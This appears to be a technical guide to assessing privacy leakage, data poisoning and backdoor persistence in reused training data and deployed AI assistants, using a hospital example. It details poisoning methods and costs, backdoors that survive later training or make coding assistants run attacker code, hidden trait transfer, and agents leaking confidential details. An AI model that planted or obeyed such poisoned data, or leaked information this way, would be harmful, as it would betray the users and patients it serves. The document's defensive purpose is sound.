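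The calculation assumes that every letter is in every retraining. If a letter is used in only one weekly update, and later updates start from the released weights, its total stays at 0.1. Training only on new data can therefore use much less of the privacy budget, the maximum total the organisation allows. The finding by Jagielski and colleagues that small updates of this kind leak more applies to training without differential privacy, so a developer should not adopt this schedule without the noise.

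The budget also covers all models trained on the letters, so if the developer trains a second model on them, its ε counts towards the same total. So does the ε of any trial run whose results affect which model the developer releases. A single training run without differential privacy removes the limit for every letter it uses, even if every other run was private.

### What counts as one record

A guarantee set for a single letter is weaker for a patient who has several. If Alice has five letters in the dataset, the limit for all of them together is five times as high. Her ε is then 0.5 for each weekly retraining and, by simple addition, 26 for the year, which offers no practical protection. Undetected duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way.

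The developer can instead protect each patient by capping the combined influence of all their letters, though this usually requires more noise or a larger dataset. The approach has a limit, because a model cannot learn much from a group of records while hiding whether the whole group was in the training data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that if a guarantee hid all the new data in an update, the new version could not be much more useful than the old one.

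In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it trained from scratch with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee has an ε of no more than 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, but the unit of protection limits what it covers. When Google's researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents, they found no detectable memorisation. They described the model as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

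VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and a fact that appears in many sequences can still influence the model noticeably. The guarantee also covers only Google's training run. If the hospital fine-tuned VaultGemma on its letters without differential privacy, the guarantee would not protect the letters.

### How well the protections work in practice

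Fu and colleagues tested differential privacy against their attack, adding up the privacy loss from all the updates. With a total ε of 10, the attack's F1 score on a small language model fell from 91% to 17%, and the model's accuracy on new text fell from 43% to 38%. An image classifier's accuracy fell much further, from 72% to 41%.

These results suggest that even a fairly large ε can defeat a particular attack. But an ε of 10 would in theory allow odds of 22,000 to 1, so a better attack might succeed. Fu and colleagues also used a δ of 0.0005 with a dataset of 8,544 records, which is loose enough to permit publishing about four of them outright. Jagielski and colleagues found only modest protection at large values of ε. In some of their tests, they measured leakage within a factor of two to four of the theoretical limit, which is a good reason to take the limit seriously.

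Less demanding protections exist, but the evidence for them is mixed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues considered it promising to restrict how much of its predictions a model reveals. But when Fu and colleagues hid everything except a small language model's final answer, the attack's F1 score fell only from 91% to 88%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model, reduced the score to 58% at the strongest setting and lowered the model's accuracy by about two percentage points. Neither measure guarantees a limit on leakage under new attacks.

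### Testing each release

A leakage estimate from someone else's experiment is a poor substitute for testing the model in question. The NSA guidance calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. For leakage, a developer can do this using marker records, often called canaries, which are invented letters that contain no real patient's details:

1. Write a set of markers in the style of real letters, each with some unusual content. Unusual records tend to leak more, so they make the test more demanding.
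2. Choose half of them at random and add these to the training data. Keep the other half out as controls.
3. After training, measure how well the new version and the one before it predict each marker.
4. Use some of the markers to choose a cut-off for deciding which ones were in the data. Apply it to the rest and count the mistakes.
5. Separately, give the model the beginning of each marker and check whether it completes the text.
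6. Keep the markers and results, and repeat the test on every later release.

The markers should go through the same cleaning and training as the real letters. The team also has to keep them out of retrieval stores and test sets, where somebody could mistake them for real patients.

Leakage assessments need to compare each release with the one before it. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) proves for simple averages that all the evidence about a record lies in the change between the releases just before and just after its insertion. Someone who sees only the final release has a harder task, because the record's effect is diluted as more data arrives. An adversary may know which change to examine. For example, Alice's employer could work it out from the date she left hospital.

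The same researchers describe how to check a claimed value of ε. The auditor repeats the training many times, with and without a marker, and records how often the attack raises a false alarm (α) and how often it misses the marker (β). The true ε must be at least

ln(max[(1 − δ − α)/β, (1 − δ − β)/α])

Suppose α is 5%, β is 40% and δ is negligible. The larger fraction is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so ε is at least about 2.5. If the developer claimed a total of 1.2, either the software or the accounting must be wrong. A careful auditor uses the upper end of the plausible range for each error rate, because a small number of runs could make the attack look better than it is.

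This kind of audit takes a lot of compute for a large model. Testing many markers in one run takes less and is still useful for comparing releases, but the formula does not directly apply to that test because markers in the same run can affect each other.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Even if an auditor did 100 runs with the marker and 100 without it and told them apart without a mistake, the result would show only that ε is at least about 3.3, at 95% confidence. An audit of that size could not expose a false claim that ε is 4. If the attack finds nothing, the lower bound on ε is zero, which is consistent with any claim.

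The attack may also be too weak. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* warns that audits using weaker attacks may greatly underestimate leakage. In an experiment with a small image classifier, Michel and colleagues found that only their attack that used the model's weights could still demonstrate leakage as the number of releases grew. A tester who can only send queries might therefore find no leakage in a model that would leak to someone with wider access.

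When a test finds no leakage, the threat model should record the result as "not detected", along with the attack, the versions compared, the number of markers and the date. If researchers later publish a stronger attack, the team can run it on the saved versions to check whether earlier releases were already exposed.

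## Assessing tampering that carries over into later models

Reuse can also spread harmful changes to the data. Suppose an attacker adds 250 false letters to the hospital's cleaned dataset in March. The developer trains the drafting model on them in April and a second model in May, and the hospital loads them into its retrieval store in June. The attacker does not have to break into any of those systems, because each team takes the letters from a source it trusts.

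A poisoned model can also compromise models built from it. Batzolis and colleagues point out that merging several models by averaging their weights can carry a backdoor from one of them into the result. They also warn that a model may behave normally until someone compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, so a team should test the version it will deploy.

They sort possible attackers into four groups by what each can reach:

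- outsiders, who can change public web pages or a supplier's data;
- insiders, such as the contractors who label letters or rank answers;
- intermediaries, who run the websites and maintain the software through which models and data pass;
- end users, who have permission to use the system and can abuse its ordinary features.

Some activists openly hope to spoil the data that models learn from, as TechRadar reports in *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The harm can also go beyond bad answers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding assistant to run an attacker's code.

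### Sources that change after review

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the images can change between the time someone compiles the list and the time a developer downloads them. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one decides what appears at the old addresses. The researchers examined ten datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For two of the largest, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images.

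They also studied datasets that copy a changing website on a known schedule. Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before the site is copied stays in the copy even after editors correct the live page. The researchers estimated that someone could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They did not expect anyone to reach such figures, because Wikipedia blocks accounts that make too many edits. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

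Some of this no longer applies, because the maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing hashes of their images. But the same gap exists wherever data can change between review and use. If a hospital manager approves a shared folder on Monday and the training software reads it on Friday, the approval does not cover any changes made in between.

### How many bad documents are enough

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

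Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

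Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of poisoned examples worked about as well. This is hard to reconcile with the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, which suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Diluting the poisoned data is not a reason for an analyst to close a poisoning threat.

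An analyst should not treat 250 documents as a safe limit either. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents in their main experiments, and they planted simple behaviours. More complicated behaviours may need more documents. But they also cite earlier work in which 100 examples were enough to change how a fine-tuned model treated chosen words.

A document planted on the web may not reach a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance for comments planted on other people's web pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

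At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. They used one public set of filters and posted nothing on real websites, so the figure could be quite different for a particular developer. Still, the result shows that an attacker may not need to control any website. The filters judged each page as a whole and did not distinguish the owner's text from a stranger's comment.

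### What a random sample can find

A common safeguard is to have people read a random sample of the data. Suppose 250 of a million documents are bad, which is 0.025%. The chance that a sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^*n*

This gives about 22% for a sample of 1,000 and about 92% for a sample of 10,000. The table shows how the percentages change as the dataset grows and the number of bad documents stays at 250.

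| Documents in the dataset | Share that is bad | Chance of a bad one in 1,000 | Chance of a bad one in 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.625% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | About 480 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 22% | 92% | About 12,000 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 2.5% | 22% | About 120,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 0.25% | 2.5% | About 1.2 million |

To have a 95% chance of coming across a tampered document, reviewers have to read about 1.2% of the documents, whatever the size of the dataset. A hospital with 40,000 letters can do this in a few days, but a company with 100 million documents probably cannot do it at all.

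These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only one in five, the 250 documents are as hard to find as 50 obvious ones, and the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 10,000 from a million falls from 92% to 39%. Graf and colleagues planted ordinary-looking questions and answers that favoured one brand over another, and a reviewer could easily pass text like this.

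Provenance records can make the search much easier. If all 250 bad documents came from one new supplier of 5,000, they make up 5% of that supplier's documents, and a sample of 100 from that supplier has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Sampling every new source separately is therefore worthwhile, however small its share of the data.

A percentage threshold is misleading for the same reason. Suppose a team accepts a dataset if it estimates that fewer than 0.01% of the documents are bad. It would reject a dataset of a million documents with 250 bad documents, because the limit is 100, but accept a dataset of 10 million with the same number, because the limit is then 1,000. The rule gets looser as the dataset grows, even though the attacker's task stays about the same. A safer rule for planted documents is to treat one confirmed case as a reason to search everything else from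 that source.

Percentages are still useful for judging general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, relates a model's overall loss of quality to the share of its training text that is corrupt. A team may reasonably set a percentage limit for misspelt or garbled letters and a separate rule for deliberate tampering.

### Whether later training removes the tampering

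Developers train a model in several stages, and the later ones might correct problems introduced in the first. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, then turned the models into chatbots with ordinary fine-tuning and preference training.

Three of the four planted behaviours survived. The models still produced gibberish or repeated private instructions when given a trigger, and they still favoured chosen products or false facts without one. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish behaviour survived even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

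*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked planted behaviours through three later stages of training. In a model with 4 billion weights, one version of the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts for about 92% of the test prompts after every stage. For another version, the figure was only 10% to 14%. Poisoned and clean models had similar average scores on standard tests (58.5% and 58.3%), so a benchmark score would not have revealed the problem.

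Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted much less. Poisoning made their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favour the chosen brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the difference was less than three points. In their smallest model, the difference fell from about 19 points to seven.

The two results for planted preferences conflict, possibly because the later training data differed. It is easier to understand why backdoors with a trigger persist. Later training mostly changes behaviour that its examples bring out, and people who don't know about a trigger won't include it in the examples.

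Backdoors introduced during fine-tuning can also remain active after further fine-tuning on other datasets, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Influences that aren't malicious can persist too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the way pre-training text portrays AI affected models' behaviour even after later training and harmless fine-tuning.

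Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but the speed varied with how the poisoned examples had entered the training run, and they could not explain the pattern. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic chatbot training. Threat modellers should therefore assume that later training may reduce the effect of a bad batch by an unknown amount, and should keep the threat open until someone has tested the particular model.

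### User feedback that returns to training

If the developer trains later models on chat logs or users' ratings, tampering can begin after a model's release. A user who repeatedly praises bad drafts, or submits false corrections to good ones, adds misleading data to the next training set. The feedback loop that Batzolis and colleagues describe can carry the problem from one version to the next. The usual defences against outsiders don't help much, because these users have valid accounts.

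Honest users can cause a similar loop. Suppose the drafting model tends to leave out patients' allergies, and busy doctors approve the drafts anyway. The approved letters enter the archive, and the next model learns from them to omit allergies. Each round adds more letters with the same omission to the archive.

The best time to guard against tampering is after collecting feedback and before training on it. The hospital can limit how much any one account contributes, keep the model's draft separate from the doctor's changes, and have a clinician check a sample against the patients' records. Checking takes clinicians' time, and it works badly if they rely on the same drafts. The hospital should also keep the label "written with the model" on each letter in the archive so that later teams can tell which letters a person wrote unaided.

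### Models that learn from other models

A model can also learn from text that other organisations' models produced. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied several organisations that each start with shared public data and their own private data. Each then publishes text from its model, collects everyone's published text and trains again.

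The researchers found that a model can learn something useful from another model's output that was missing from its own data, but that the models' performance on shared tasks also becomes more alike. The hospital's private letters could therefore influence a competitor's model even if the hospital never shares them. Two suppliers' models may also make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

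The more dramatic risk is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated text get steadily worse. Rare material disappears first, because a model produces it less often than it appeared in the original data. A model that drafts medical letters might lose the ability to write about unusual blood disorders but still write good letters about common fractures.

How serious this is depends on what happens to the real data. In early experiments, each generation trained only on the previous one's output. In a simple statistical version of that setup, the error caused by random noise is about ten times as large after ten generations as after one. If developers instead keep the real data and add each new batch of generated data to it, the error grows as

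1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original error. Vu and colleagues cite recent work that extends this limit well beyond the simple case, although most of the supporting experiments used small models. They also consider total replacement unrealistic, because the companies that document their training data usually reuse old data when they update a model.

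Collapse is therefore a lower priority for a team that keeps its real letters and can tell them from generated ones. The limit applies to average error, so the team should still test rare conditions separately. It also offers no protection against poisoned documents. Each retraining on the real letters adds to the privacy loss discussed earlier.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Developers often have one model, the teacher, write training examples for another, the student. They then filter out unsuitable examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that filtering may not be enough. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed any in the wrong format, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

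The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, and when the data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as checkers could reliably find the trait in the data. The signal seems to consist of slight statistical patterns rather than anything in the text's meaning.

The main limit is that the effect generally needs a teacher and student built on the same base model. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the two start from identical weights, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between different models. Cloud and colleagues' paper has since appeared in *Nature*.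 According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. In their experiments on open models, it appeared with some settings of LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, and in 13% with none. However, Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

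Fragile effects can still persist across generations of models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the owl experiment over ten generations, each trained on numbers generated by the one before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, its student in 56%, and the tenth generation in 21%. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of the model's internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. They chose two of their three teachers because those produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical. Even so, a behavioural test under one set of instructions can miss a trait that appears under another.

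Other 2026 studies make the limits look less reassuring. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to cheat at tasks both transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a related effect, created by selecting innocent-looking examples from existing preference data, that does carry over to different student models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also worked across models and survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example.

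The ordinary case, with no attacker, matters more for the hospital. If version 1 of the drafting model writes synthetic letters to train version 2, the two versions probably share a base model. Removing names from the letters protects patients but may not prevent version 1's unwanted behaviour from passing to version 2. The hospital should therefore test version 1 before using its letters, record which model wrote each letter, and consider generating the letters with a model built on a different base. That model may write worse letters, and the results of Draganov and colleagues suggest that switching to it would not stop a deliberate attack.

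Testing the student is also necessary but difficult. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that earlier methods for finding or reducing the effect require the tester to know which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone could miss it.

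### Telling tampering from drift

Data also changes without tampering. In data drift, the data a model receives in use stops resembling its training data, either gradually or suddenly. This can happen when a hospital opens a new ward, merges with another hospital or changes how it reports blood tests.

The NSA guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but a poor way to determine the cause. One of the guidance's own examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, would cause an abrupt change. An attacker can also make changes slowly by adding a few documents a month, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

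The mistake can be costly because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data. If the recent data contains the poison, the team will have trained it into the model while trying to fix the problem. Before retraining, the analyst can take these steps:

1. Run the old and new model versions on a test set saved before the change. If only the new version does worse, suspect its training data or the training run.
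2. Run the old version on current letters. If it does well on the saved test set but badly on these, the incoming data has changed.
3. Break the results down by source. A new template should affect every ward that uses it, whereas a change confined to one contributor or account needs an explanation.
4. Look for a cause that somebody can confirm, such as a dated notice from the laboratory about new units.

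If nobody can confirm a cause, the team should hold back the new data and record the change as unexplained. If the team records it as "probably drift", people tend to treat drift as the confirmed cause by the next review.

### What each control costs and how it fails

No single control covers all the ways in which tampering can spread. The table gives the main ones for the shared dataset itself.

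| Threat | Control | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source changes between review and training | Pinned versions: train only on the exact copy that reviewers approved | Storage, and data that is less up to date | The approved copy was already bad |
| Someone plants documents just before collection | Quarantine: hold new data for a fixed period and review it | Delay and reviewers' time | The documents look normal to reviewers |
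| One contributor supplies enough documents to plant a behaviour | Source limits: cap what each contributor can add | Useful data from large, honest contributors | The attacker uses many accounts |
| A new batch changes a model's behaviour | Clean baseline: compare with a model trained without the batch | A second training run | The behaviour needs an unknown trigger |
| A bad batch has already reached a model | Rollback: return to an earlier version | Lost improvements, and storage for old versions | The tampering is older than the oldest saved version |

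Pinning is easy if the team saves its own copy of the data, but a team that keeps only the addresses and hashes can lose much of it. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found that 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, even though people often resize or re-save images for harmless reasons.

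The same researchers estimated that quarantining Wikipedia edits for a day before they enter the dataset, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. The delay helps because thousands of people read and correct Wikipedia. A folder of discharge letters will be no safer after a day if nobody opens it, so the hospital has to assign someone to review it. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of a web page and treating newly added comments as riskier, which would also help reviewers decide where to look.

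Limits on each source should be numbers of documents, not percentages. If the hospital accepts at most 50 letters from each outside clinic, an attacker would need five clinics to supply 250. This limit would be impractical for the hospital's own wards, which may each write thousands of letters a year, so the wards need closer checks on who can add or change letters.

A clean baseline has to match the new model in everything except the suspect data. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the smallest clean model already favoured the attacker's chosen brand 55.3% of the time. A lightly poisoned model of the same size did so 58.3% of the time, so poisoning accounted for only three percentage points of the apparent bias. The comparison can also miss tampering. Zhang and colleagues found that, without the trigger, models poisoned to produce gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones. If both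 models start from the same poisoned base, both will contain its backdoor.

Rollback works only if the team knows which data each saved version learned from. In the earlier lineage graph, the hospital could replace version 2 of the model with version 1, but the chat log used to train version 2 would still contain the bad text. Unless someone quarantines the log, version 3 will learn from it too. If every saved version learned from the bad batch, the remaining option is to retrain without it. The team should also keep the saved versions private, because comparing them can leak information.

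## Assessing a move to a new deployment context

A model can become riskier without any change to its weights or data. Suppose the hospital has an assistant that answers doctors' questions by retrieving discharge letters, and wants to offer it to patients on its website. The letters, the model and the software stay the same, but thousands of new people can ask questions. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's federal cyber security office, that a risk assessment will vary with the application and the group of users.

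### Describing a flow of information

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that helps with this kind of assessment. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that people should gather and pass on information according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as health care or education. A norm is a shared expectation about how people behave, whether or not anyone has written it down. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information using five parameters:

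- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence".

Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. Alice expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her blood disorder, but telling her employer would be a serious breach, even though only the recipient and the terms of sharing differ.

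The theory is useful for reused data because it can reveal a change even when the data stays the same. Nissenbaum gives the example of court records that anyone could read on paper at a courthouse before the court put them online. Comparing the five parameters before and after shows that the recipients and terms are quite different, although officials may say that nothing has changed because the records were always public.

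### The same letter before and after the move

Suppose the doctors' assistant shows Alice's letter only to the doctors treating her, and the hospital then opens the assistant to patients without writing new access rules.

| Parameter | Doctors' assistant | Website assistant | Is an expectation broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The hospital, through a doctor who can judge the answer | The hospital, with no clinician involved | Yes: Alice expects a clinician to decide what leaves her record |
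| Recipient | Doctors treating Alice | Anyone with a patient account | Yes: strangers could learn her diagnosis |
| Subject | Alice, and relatives named in her family history | The same people | No |
| Type of information | Diagnoses, treatment and doctors' suspicions | The same | Yes, for suspicions that doctors noted only for colleagues |
| Terms | In confidence, for her treatment | To answer patients' enquiries | Yes: she did not share it for this |

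One deployment usually creates several flows, and each needs its own comparison. Alice reading her own letter is reasonable, and may be better than waiting for a copy in the post. Her husband reading it through her account is a second flow, and a stranger reading it is a third. The hospital could prevent the stranger's access by limiting each account to its owner's letters, but Alice could still read about a suspected cancer before anyone has spoken to her. To prevent that, the hospital might hold back new letters until a clinician has approved them.

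The analyst should also consider what the assistant can infer. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data also suffice for conclusions drawn from it. A list of prescriptions may seem harmless to a receptionist, for instance, but an assistant could use it to work out that a patient is pregnant.

A new use of data can be acceptable even if it breaks an expectation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) explain in *Position* that the theory then requires an assessment at three levels: who gains and loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For example, doctors in the United States must report certain diseases to the authorities. Some patients may object, but the reports protect public health.

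### Who decides what is appropriate?

The main criticism of contextual integrity is that norms are hard to specify. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, cites earlier critics who argue that careful analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. He expects this uncertainty to favour companies if courts adopt the theory, since a company can pay for skilled arguments that its new use of data serves a worthy purpose. The same could happen inside an organisation, where the team that wants to launch a product often fills in the assessment.

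Shvartzshnaider and Duddu defend the theory but criticise how researchers test language models against it. They reviewed nine studies and found that none had properly established the norms or examined whether they were legitimate. Several used laws or survey answers instead. Laws are a poor substitute because a legal act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still invade someone's privacy. Survey answers show what people prefer, which may differ from what a setting requires.

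These objections are a good reason not to treat the completed table as a verdict. It is still useful for finding problems, because two analysts who disagree about whether a flow is acceptable can usually agree that its recipient has changed. Someone outside the product team should make the final decision, and the threat model should record that person's name and reasons. It also helps to ask a few patients and clinicians what they expect before showing them the proposed system.

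### How well models and agents respect norms

Recent tests suggest that it is unsafe for an organisation to rely on the model to identify what it should not reveal, even when nobody is attacking the system.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks. Each task required an agent to find information and send some of it to another person while holding back sensitive details. DeepSeek-R1 revealed at least one sensitive detail in 15.8% of tasks, the lowest share, and Grok-3 did so in 50.9%, the highest. DeepSeek-R1's result is less impressive because it passed on only 53% of the information that the recipients needed.

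Agents were generally more careful with people outside the company. GPT-4.1 revealed sensitive information in 42.5% of tasks that involved messaging a superior and 8.3% of those that involved messaging an outsider. These figures are rough because there were only about 25 tasks of each kind, but they show that a test with one type of recipient may not predict what happens with another. The hospital should therefore test the website assistant with patients as recipients, whatever its record with doctors.

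*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found higher rates when it tested 15 agents on 117 tasks involving personal calendars, messages and shopping lists. On average, agents leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of tasks, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list. The model sent all 12, including four that the colleague should not have seen.

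The researchers used software to search for tasks that made other models leak, so these averages do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks. How well an agent completes tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether it will leak. Developers have since released newer models, so a team should test the version it plans to use.

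Instructions can help, but the two studies differ on how much, and substantial leakage remained in both. Goel and Gurevych told three models to identify the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. Leakage in the tasks that the models attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the models included the required information more often. A similar instruction in CI-Work reduced GPT-5's violations only from 27.8% to 22.1%, and the share of necessary information it passed on fell from 93% to 85%. GPT-5 had less room to improve that share because it was already passing on nearly everything it should.

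Even careful tests may miss risks that build up over time. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes its benchmark as the first known to follow a single agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. A hospital assistant would work in those conditions.

### Choosing between retrieval and fine-tuning

Because models are unreliable judges, it is safer to control what reaches them. With retrieval, ordinary software can check each user's permissions before the model sees a document. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, describe such a design, which works as follows:

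1. The assistant searches for documents that might answer the user's question.
2. The search software produces a list of candidates without releasing their contents.
3. A gate compares the user's role, and the patients assigned to them, with the label on each document.
4. The system fetches only the documents that the gate allows.
5. The model receives those documents and writes an answer.

The gate checks access before the system ranks the documents, because even their order could reveal something about their contents. It does not use the wording of the question, so rephrasing a question cannot widen a user's access. It also blocks anything that no rule allows. If the hospital opened the assistant to patients but forgot to write rules for them, they would receive no letters.

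The gate's accuracy depends on its labels. Thornton and colleagues tested it on 105 invented documents and 24 users, making 2,520 possible requests, and it applied the human-written labels correctly every time. They then asked language models to write the labels. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With these labels, the gate wrongly allowed between 9 and 64 requests, depending on the model. When the models labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the decisions varied.

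One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements, but this does not explain why the models' own answers were inconsistent. Thornton and colleagues' explanation is that a document's contents show how sensitive it is but not who may read it. The models also made mistakes when the rules came from law. On 214 cases based on US court decisions about medical privacy, the most accurate model was right 87.8% of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

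Fine-tuning offers no equivalent check. Suppose 30 doctors may read the letters from one ward, 25 may read those from another, and five of these doctors work on both. With retrieval, all 50 doctors can use one assistant and each sees only the permitted letters. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on both sets, any user might extract a letter from either ward, so only the five doctors who work on both should use it. In general, if *P*(*d*) is the set of people allowed to read document *d*, the people who may safely query the model are those in

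*P*(*d*₁) ∩ *P*(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*d*ₙ)

where ∩ means "who are also in". Adding a document can make this group smaller but never larger.

| Question | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Can two users have access to different letters? | Yes, if software checks every request | Not reliably, because both query the same weights |
| What must happen before a new group can use it? | Someone writes rules for the group | Someone confirms that every member may read every letter, or retrains the model |
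| What does a partner get with a copy of the model? | No letters, unless the hospital also shares the store | Anything the weights have memorised |
| What is the main weakness? | Wrong or outdated permissions | No permissions inside the weights |

Thornton and colleagues mention a partial solution for fine-tuning, in which developers train a small, separate set of extra weights for each permission group. This is practical for a few stable groups but less so for a hospital where each doctor has different patients.

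Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to inappropriately share information it receives later. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning two small OpenAI models on ordinary customer-support conversations lowered their scores on a test of appropriate sharing by 17% and 19%, although their results on a standard safety test changed by no more than 2%. Training on mathematics problems had almost no effect. The steepest falls, averaging 70%, came from training on examples in which an assistant used, without asking, whatever information it could reach. An organisation that adapts a model for customers could easily cause this problem and miss it in its usual safety tests.

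The hospital's best choice is probably to retrieve facts from real letters and, if necessary, fine-tune the model on invented ones to teach it the right format. The hospital should then repeat the tests of whether the model reveals confidential information.

### Copies that outlast a change of access

Retrieval works only if the stored permissions are up to date. In February 2025, the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still return material from private GitHub code repositories. The repositories had once been public, some only briefly, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved copies. Microsoft had already removed public links to these copies, but Copilot could still reach them. Lasso identified more than 20,000 affected repositories from over 16,000 organisations.

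This happened because the owners changed who could read the original, and the change did not reach the copy. Neither the code nor the model had to change. A hospital would have the same problem if it restricted a letter in its main archive but updated the retrieval store's permissions only once a week. Before a launch, the team should restrict a test document at its source and measure how long the assistant can still quote it.

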